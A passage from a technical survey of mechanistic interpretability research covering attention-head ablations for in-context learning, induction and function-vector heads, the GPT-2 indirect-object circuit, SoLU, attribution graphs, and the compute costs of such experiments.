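In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (December 2022) studied how much of OPT-66B is needed to perform tasks from a prompt. The model has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, 4,608 in total. They tested it with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt on 14 datasets, which cover science questions, common-sense reasoning and eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard language benchmark.

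For the 64 MLP layers, they removed each one separately and measured the change in accuracy. Doing this for every head would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

importance = average of |aᵀ ∂L/∂a|

Here a is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The product aᵀ ∂L/∂a approximates how much the loss would change if a were set to zero, and one forward and backward pass is enough to compute it for every head. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head that makes the answer worse can score as highly as one that helps.

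They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads (roughly 3,200) were gone. For MLP layers, the limit was about 20% with no examples in the prompt and 10% with one or five.

| Examples in prompt | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
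| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

Redundancy is less of a problem here than in single-head ablations. If two heads had low scores only because each could replace the other, removing both would have lowered accuracy. The 70% figure may be too low, since Bansal and colleagues didn't recalculate the scores as they removed heads, and they acknowledge that this simple procedure isn't optimal.

But average accuracy on these tasks is a coarse measure. The intact model did poorly on one of them, so removing heads couldn't lower its accuracy much, and on two others accuracy without examples in the prompt rose after 70% of the heads were removed. A model can also answer many of these questions from what it learned in training, so stable accuracy doesn't show that it can still learn from examples in the prompt.

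The important heads were mostly in the middle layers and overlapped between tasks. The head rankings for ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, and COPA, which asks about causes and effects, had a correlation of only 0.13, but 71% of the top 30% of heads for one were also in the top 30% for the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

Bansal and colleagues also scored every head on prefix matching and copying, the two behaviours that define an induction head. Few heads scored high on prefix matching, and these were in the upper half of the network. Many more scored high on copying. To see whether induction heads were important for the tasks, the team added up the prefix-matching scores of the heads that remained at each step of the removal. The total fell slowly until 40% of the heads were gone and then steeply, so the least important heads contributed little prefix matching. Heads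 that were important with examples in the prompt tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than those that were important without examples.

Bansal and colleagues took this overlap as evidence that induction heads do more than literal copying. Ablating the induction heads themselves would have given stronger evidence, but they did not do this. Between 40% and 70% of heads removed, the model also lost prefix-matching ability quickly while its average accuracy held up, so it apparently did not need all of that ability for these tasks.

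### Removing induction heads from Llama 3 and InternLM2

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested the effect of removing induction heads from two newer models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over ordinary text. This method, called mean ablation, keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal than replacing the output with zeros would. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

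Some of the tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In one, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". In this two-label version, no example in the prompt shared a word with the query, so the model had to match categories rather than words.

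| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, alternating letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
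| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

The prompts contained 10 examples for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks. Removing the top induction heads reduced performance much more than removing random heads in both models, though the larger model's performance fell less on most tasks.

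On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much the model gained from ten examples compared with none. In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads cut this gain by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the whole gain disappeared. Hate speech detection was an exception, since removing induction heads from Llama did not do clearly more damage than removing random ones. Measuring the gain suits the question better than the raw accuracy that Bansal and colleagues used, because it excludes what the model could do without examples.

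A further experiment left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. At a colon, for example, a head could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In most tests on Llama, blocking this pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and on InternLM2 it usually did more. The blocked heads had to spread their attention over other tokens, so they may have copied misleading information instead of contributing nothing.

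Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of learning from examples. But their random-token test doesn't show what the chosen heads do on real prompts, and they note that their experiments can't rule out other mechanisms.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Their method is similar to causal tracing, except that it corrupts the examples in the prompt instead of the subject.

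Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Spain". The experimenter first runs many correct prompts of this kind and averages each head's output at the last token. Next, the experimenter shuffles the capitals, so that France might be paired with Lima, and the model becomes less likely to answer "Madrid". Finally, the experimenter replaces one head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

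effect = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

A large effect means that the head's average output helps the model recover the task. That output is averaged over many countries, so it can't simply contain "Madrid". Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over many tasks and selected the strongest heads, ten in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is the function vector that Da Silva and colleagues later used for steering.

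The researchers tested each vector by adding it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model. They used six simple tasks and only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
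| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors had little effect in late layers, so they seem to trigger later computation rather than supply the answer directly. They also worked in unfamiliar sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of the given word 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

In GPT-J, the selected heads mostly attended from the last token to the answers in the examples. An induction head could show the same pattern, since each answer follows a marker like the one at the end of the prompt. But some of the selected heads didn't behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

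This similarity also weakens the evidence from Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment. Blocking a head's attention to earlier labels would disrupt a function-vector head as well as an induction head, so the damage doesn't show which mechanism the model was using.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate induction heads from function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Removing heads with high induction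 scores could therefore also remove some that help represent the task.

To control for this, they removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation on 1% to 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

Without this control, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With the control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally, so a study of only small models would have missed the difference.

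The comparison is biased because it ranks the two kinds of head by different standards. A function-vector score measures how much a head helps produce the right answer on prompts with examples, so removing the top scorers would be expected to lower accuracy on other prompts of that kind, whereas an induction score only measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt chose and tested the heads on separate tasks, which avoids selecting heads for one particular task but doesn't remove the function-vector heads' advantage. Still, the bias doesn't explain why removing the remaining induction heads did so little.

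The choice of tasks may explain some of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova. Their model could often find the right label, "Foo" or "Bar", in an earlier example and copy it. For tasks such as naming a capital, which are common in work on function vectors, the examples show what kind of answer to give but usually not the answer itself. Running the controlled ablation on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would help separate the effects of the task from those of the missing control, but nobody seems to have done this.

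Removing heads from a finished model also can't show whether it needed them earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found strong induction heads by around step 1,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models first learn induction and then build the more effective mechanism from it. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, with induction becoming a smaller part of what they do. Removing induction heads during training would be a better test of whether function-vector heads depend on them.

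### Falling loss and few-shot accuracy

Much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Olsson and colleagues measured falling loss, while Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt measured both the fall in loss and few-shot accuracy in the same models. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. The original claim may therefore be partly right about falling loss but wrong about few-shot learning.

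In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head didn't affect the fall in loss much more than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues saw in small models. The two studies differ in architecture, training text and ablation method, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

The fall in loss can also be misleading as a measure of how useful a head is. Suppose that removing two different groups of heads has these invented effects:

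| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Group A removed | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Group B removed | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Removing group A harms prediction of the 500th token more than removing group B does, but it harms prediction of the 50th token just as much as the 500th. The score compares these two positions, so it changes only when group B is removed.

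Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found something similar in a standard 3-billion-parameter model. Removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But when they removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position, removing function-vector heads did more damage over most of the 4,096-token context. That damage levelled off early, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer.

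### What survives of the original claim

Kapl and colleagues also show that training can change the relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads. They compared the standard model with two others of the same effective depth, 36 layers. One started with four layers and grew by repeatedly copying layers from the middle of the network. The other passed its hidden states through the same block of eight layers twice. Removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt both of these models more than the standard one, on few-shot tasks as well as on the fall in loss. In the model that grew, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three models.

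Olsson and colleagues' weaker claim, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models, now has causal support. Their stronger claim, that induction heads account for most of it, looks wrong for few-shot learning in standard models above about 1 billion parameters. The stronger claim remains possible when in-context learning is measured by falling loss. Induction heads affect the size of that fall more than function-vector heads do, but this doesn't show that they produce most of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, says that induction becomes more complex in larger models but still works by matching repeated sequences. Even if true, this doesn't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction.

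Comparing two kinds of attention head also leaves out MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations of the strongest induction head in eight small open models, on a test of copying repeated sequences. In Pythia 70M, removing this head lowered the score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, removing the MLP had a similar or larger effect than removing the head. Removing a whole MLP is a much bigger intervention than removing one head, so the MLP isn't necessarily more important for copying. But induction heads evidently depend on other parts of the model, even for a task they perform almost by definition.

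## Reverse-engineering complete circuits

Removing heads can show which ones a model needs, but not how they work together. By the end of 2022, researchers had explained whole computations step by step only in small models. The most detailed explanation came that November, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They looked for the circuit, or set of connected components, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object.

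They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The task is still a common test case, but scores depend on how success is defined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because the correct name had to beat every other token and not just the repeated name.

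### The indirect-object circuit

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 attention heads together do roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Layers (from zero) | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | Mark "and" as the token that followed the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
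| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", attend to "and" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | At the last token, turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

An induction head that attends to "and" would normally raise the logit of "and". Here the circuit uses the head's output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the last token, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend mainly to "Mary".

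The signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position. To separate them, the team replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from sentences in which one or both parts were wrong. Reversing the position alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" received the higher logit. Reversing the identity alone lowered the difference only to 1.77. GPT-2 small therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on its identity.

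They also checked for pointer arithmetic, the alternative induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. No head had a significant effect on the induction heads' queries, so the induction heads seem to use the standard mechanism on this task.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching does not easily show which heads supply which. If an experimenter replaces one head's output, every later component receives the change, and the effect on the answer combines all the routes between them. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one route at a time. They paired each sentence with an altered version that had three different names, such as "Anna", "Tom" and "Lucy", and therefore no repeated name. Testing whether a head affects the name movers' queries takes four runs:

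1. Run the original sentence and save all activations.
2. Run the altered sentence and save all activations.
3. Run the original again, but give the tested head its output from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Save the queries that the name movers would compute.
4. Run the original once more with those queries in place, let later components respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

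The team started at the output and worked backwards. Path patching to the logits identified the name movers, path patching to their queries identified the S-inhibition heads, and further rounds traced the circuit back to the previous-token heads. At each step they also looked at where the new heads attended and tested their supposed function. For the name movers, they passed the hidden state of a name through the weights that determine what a head copies. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

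In the third run, the MLPs recompute while the other heads stay fixed. A path that counts as direct can therefore still pass through MLPs, and the method does not isolate their role.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good explanation. The first is faithfulness: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the full model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with averages from the altered sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

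A faithful circuit may still be incomplete, because a model may have backup components. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as backup heads took over. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it looked more faithful than the full circuit.

The completeness test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. They performed alike when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit evidently leaves out something that GPT-2 small can use, which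 the team could not identify.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. The team showed that each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value after they removed a suitable set of other heads. This is a lenient standard, and two of the backup heads contributed only about 0.04.

The circuit helped the team predict a mistake. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The model originally ranked "John" above "Mary" 0.7% of the time, and adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised that to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John, the rate was 0.4%. The team acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

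The largest gap in the explanation is the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit explains how information about the names moves between tokens, but not what the MLPs do to it.

### Why larger models were harder

Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. A small number of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits, but some of them attended to neither name. The team could apply the same method, but did not find all the same components and had no algorithm for GPT-2 medium to compare with the one for GPT-2 small. Size may not be the only obstacle, since informal work suggests that GPT-Neo 125M, which is about as large as GPT-2 small, does the task by combining MLPs.

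The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of heads. GPT-2 small has about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers, while GPT-NeoX-20B has about 3.9 million. In each pair, the earlier head can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. Software can search these connections, but in 2022 a person still had to study the attention patterns, guess what each head did and design a test.

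MLP neurons were a more basic problem. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A researcher who traced a circuit to a polysemantic neuron would not know which of its meanings mattered.

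### Softmax linear units

In June 2022 Anthropic tried to make the neurons themselves easier to read. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the MLP's usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x contains the inputs to all neurons in the layer and the multiplication is entry by entry. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that uses one neuron therefore keeps its strength and a feature spread over many loses it, which should encourage the model to give features their own neurons.

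Used alone, the new function made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. An extra layer normalisation after it restored almost all the lost performance. The team trained models with and without the change, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters).

To compare them, three of the researchers examined 60 random neurons from each of ten models without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at text that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

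| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference in the 64-layer model is only about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise, or that SoLU may work differently in very deep models.

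SoLU gave the team some insight into large models. Early neurons often combined tokens into words or distinguished between languages, and one responded to "die" only in German. Some middle neurons were more abstract, including one for numbers that count people. Late neurons helped turn words back into tokens, for instance by promoting "rag" after "st" to spell "stragglers". The team had made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models. Voita and colleagues later found thousands of simple token detectors in OPT, so this difficulty may depend partly on the activation function.

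But the extra normalisation may also hide features, because it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has weakened. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

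Anthropic later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The 60% figure therefore describes neurons when they are most active. Even if every neuron were readable, understanding a model like GPT-3, which has millions of them, would still have required some way to summarise how they work together.

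### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind made the first serious attempt at circuit analysis in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a private model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They examined how the model, once it has identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces the matching letter. Only the largest model in the family could do this. On MMLU, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B model scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

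To find the last part of the circuit, the team multiplied each component's output by the unembedding and measured how much it favoured the correct letter over the other three. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the team replaced these components' outputs with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer instead.

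The most interesting heads, called correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They depend on other heads that bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. A few of the remaining heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer is.

The team next asked which features the correct-letter heads use to identify the right letter. Each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions, but the team could compress them to three without harming performance. This is partly because the task has only four letters, and three dimensions are just enough to place four points at equal distances from one another. The compressed vectors seemed to encode a letter's place in the list. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, patching in the compressed attention recovered only a third to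 a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The method carried over to a model with several hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The study doesn't show whether any algorithm carries over between models, because smaller models in the family could not do the task and the team examined no other large model. The explanation is much less complete than the one for GPT-2 small. It covers how the model selects a letter but not how it determines the correct answer, and most of the circuit before the correct-letter heads is unknown. Lieberum and colleagues also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They described the manual work as very labour-intensive and called for automation.

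### The same circuit in different Pythia models

The Pythia models share their design and training data, which makes it easier to test whether an algorithm stays the same as models grow. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They studied indirect object identification and three other simple tasks, including choosing a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732.

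They automated the search with a gradient-based method that scores every connection in a fixed number of runs, however large the model. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Even so, they left out the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required.

For the indirect-object task, they worked out the algorithm in Pythia 160M by hand and then measured how well it described the larger models. For each step, they compared the effect of the expected heads with the effect of all heads that could have influenced that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half, and for more than 70% in the final step, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70M model did not learn the task.)

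The algorithm therefore largely carried over, as did most types of component. However, Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Heads like GPT-2's negative name movers help in Pythia, because they lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the correct one. The test started from a known algorithm, so it could miss a second mechanism that supplied the rest of the effect.

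Individual heads were much less stable, even within one model. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the algorithm stayed the same. A list of the heads in a finished model may be out of date after further training, even if the explanation of what they do together is still right.

Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that the results come from one model family and from tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow several algorithms, and larger models could then use different ones.

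### Attribution graphs

Researchers eventually found a way to work around unreadable neurons without a new architecture. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations of a one-layer transformer into features that are easier to interpret than neurons. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to whole computations in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs' output using features that can each contribute to several later layers. They developed the method on an 18-layer model, and a companion study applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

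The result for one prompt is an attribution graph, whose nodes include input tokens, active features and possible output tokens. The method fixes the attention weights and normalisation at the values they took on that prompt, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. In the simpler version with a separate transcoder for each layer, the contribution of source feature s to target feature t is

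contribution = a(s) × e(t)ᵀ J d(s)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, d(s) is the vector it writes to the residual stream, J describes how that vector reaches the target's layer, and e(t) is the vector the target uses to read its input. The contributions to a target add up exactly to its input before the nonlinear function. Researchers can therefore trace an output back through the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues could not. Anthropic treats the graphs as hypotheses and tests them by changing features in the original model.

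This let researchers trace intermediate steps in a production model on many kinds of prompt, not just on a task with a fixed template. One finding, which Willison (2025) noted in the blog post *27th March 2025*, was that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Other researchers have since applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, which reads images as well as text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026), and adapted it to models that generate images (*DifFRACT*, 2026).

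Attribution graphs still leave a lot out. A transcoder never reproduces the MLPs perfectly, so the graphs contain error nodes for the remainder. These nodes affect the output but have no interpretation. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output. And each graph describes a single prompt, so researchers have to infer a general algorithm from many graphs.

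Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out how the model determines where to attend. In the sentence about John and Mary, a graph could trace "Mary" from its own token to the output, but it couldn't explain why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". The S-inhibition heads cause this by changing the name movers' queries, so the graph would omit the main step of the GPT-2 small circuit. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for building these graphs, cites work by researchers who have begun to trace attention through features too.

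People also still do much of the interpretation. Human experts derived the final circuits in the Gemma study, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically because labelling them by hand is laborious. AI agents might take over more of this work, but well-known circuits are a poor test of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit from published accounts. GPT-5 got most of the roles right but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An agent could therefore score well on this circuit by recalling the literature, without analysing the model.

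## What compute and access left untested

Most of the 2021 and 2022 studies left some experiments untried on larger models. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads only from small models. Meng and colleagues traced facts in a 20-billion-parameter model but edited them only in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and outside researchers could do neither with GPT-3. Rough arithmetic suggests that the compute required explains only some of these gaps.

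### Memory

At 16 bits per parameter, a model's weights take up about 2 GB of memory per billion parameters. Experiments need more memory for activations and sometimes for gradients. The table estimates both from the models' dimensions, which for OPT come from *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper on pruning language models.

| Model | Weights | Hidden states and MLP neurons, one 512-token text | Weights plus a gradient for each |
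|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3 GB | 0.4 GB | 6 GB |
| GPT-J | 12 GB | 0.6 GB | 24 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 40 GB | 1.4 GB | 80 GB |
| OPT-66B | 132 GB | 3 GB | 264 GB |
| OPT-175B | 350 GB | 6 GB | 700 GB |

GPT-J's activations for a single text take up little space, but saving them for 10,000 texts of 512 tokens would take about 6 terabytes. This is one reason to compute statistics where the model runs, as Anthropic's Garcon did, instead of saving all the activations.

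Few of the methods need a gradient for every weight. Causal tracing and ablation need no gradients, and the search for knowledge neurons needs them only for neurons. ROME freezes the weights while it optimises a single vector, then changes one matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model takes far more memory because it stores a gradient for every weight, and the usual optimiser adds running averages for each one. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB for GPT-J.

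Meng and colleagues timed their edits to GPT-2 XL on an NVIDIA A6000, a 48 GB GPU. GPT-J fits on that card even at four bytes per parameter, but GPT-NeoX-20B fits only at two bytes, with about 8 GB to spare. To edit GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME would also need 2.4 GB for its matrix C, at four bytes per entry, plus room for the gradient calculation. That is tight but probably not impossible, and a second GPU would have provided enough memory. The same group edited GPT-NeoX-20B with MEMIT later in 2022, and Cohen and colleagues ran ROME on it in 2023.

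Computing time also doesn't easily explain why the group tested 5,500 fewer edits on GPT-J than on GPT-2 XL. In the group's later MEMIT study, 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J took 12.3 hours, so another 5,500 would have taken about seven hours. Evaluation takes longer than editing because the model must also generate text from ten prompts for each record, but it would still take only days on one GPU.

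### The cost of tracing a fact

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The GPU-hours below are estimates, not figures that the researchers published. They are based on an assumed GPU speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's A100.

A full causal trace of a six-token prompt in GPT-NeoX-20B restores each token's state at each of 44 layers. With ten samples of noise, this takes 2,640 runs and processes about 16,000 tokens. For 1,000 prompts, it comes to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or under two GPU-hours. Tracing MLP and attention outputs as well would triple the computation. Short prompts use a GPU inefficiently, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the whole experiment, including these extra traces, would take a little over two days on one GPU. A university group could run causal tracing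 at 20 billion parameters, provided it could load the model.

### The missing ablations

Ablating every head costs much more, mainly because the in-context learning score is an average over long stretches of ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues ran each ablation on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens, or 5.12 million tokens, and repeated this for every head at every snapshot. The number of operations is therefore

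heads × snapshots × 5.12 million × 2N

where N is the number of parameters. For the 13-billion-parameter model, with 1,600 heads and 14 snapshots, the result is about 3 × 10²¹. For a small six-layer model with 72 heads, 200 snapshots and about 42 million parameters, it is about 6 × 10¹⁸.

| Model | Heads | Snapshots | GPU-hours per snapshot | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 layers (ablated) | 72 | 200 | 0.09 | 17 |
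| 10 layers, 200M | 200 | 15 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 16 layers, 810M | 512 | 15 | 12 | 180 |
| 24 layers, 2.7B | 1,152 | 15 | 88 | 1,300 |
| 40 layers, 13B | 1,600 | 14 | 590 | 8,300 |
| OPT-66B | 4,608 | 1 | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| OPT-175B | 9,216 | 1 | 46,000 | 46,000 |

The parameter counts for Anthropic's models leave out the unembedding. Including it would more than double the estimate for the small six-layer model but add about 3% for the largest one, so the ratio of their sizes would fall from about 480 to 220.

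In a footnote, Olsson and colleagues attribute the missing ablations to the compute required, which they say grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters. They reason that the compute for one ablation is proportional to N and that the number of heads grows as N^0.33. In their own table of models, the number of heads grows faster. From the 13-million-parameter model to the 2.7-billion one, parameters increase about 208 times and heads 36 times, which is close to N^0.67, so total compute grows as roughly N^1.67. The exponent of 0.33 fits the number of layers, but wider layers in this series also have more heads.

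The full set of ablations for the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken one GPU almost a year, or 100 GPUs three and a half days. That is around 15% of the compute used to train the model, given about six operations per parameter per token and a training run of roughly 250 billion tokens. The run length is implied by the team's statement that the sudden change in training, at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, comes about 1–2% of the way through for large models. This was a lot of compute for an interpretability team to request from a company that also had products and other research to run.

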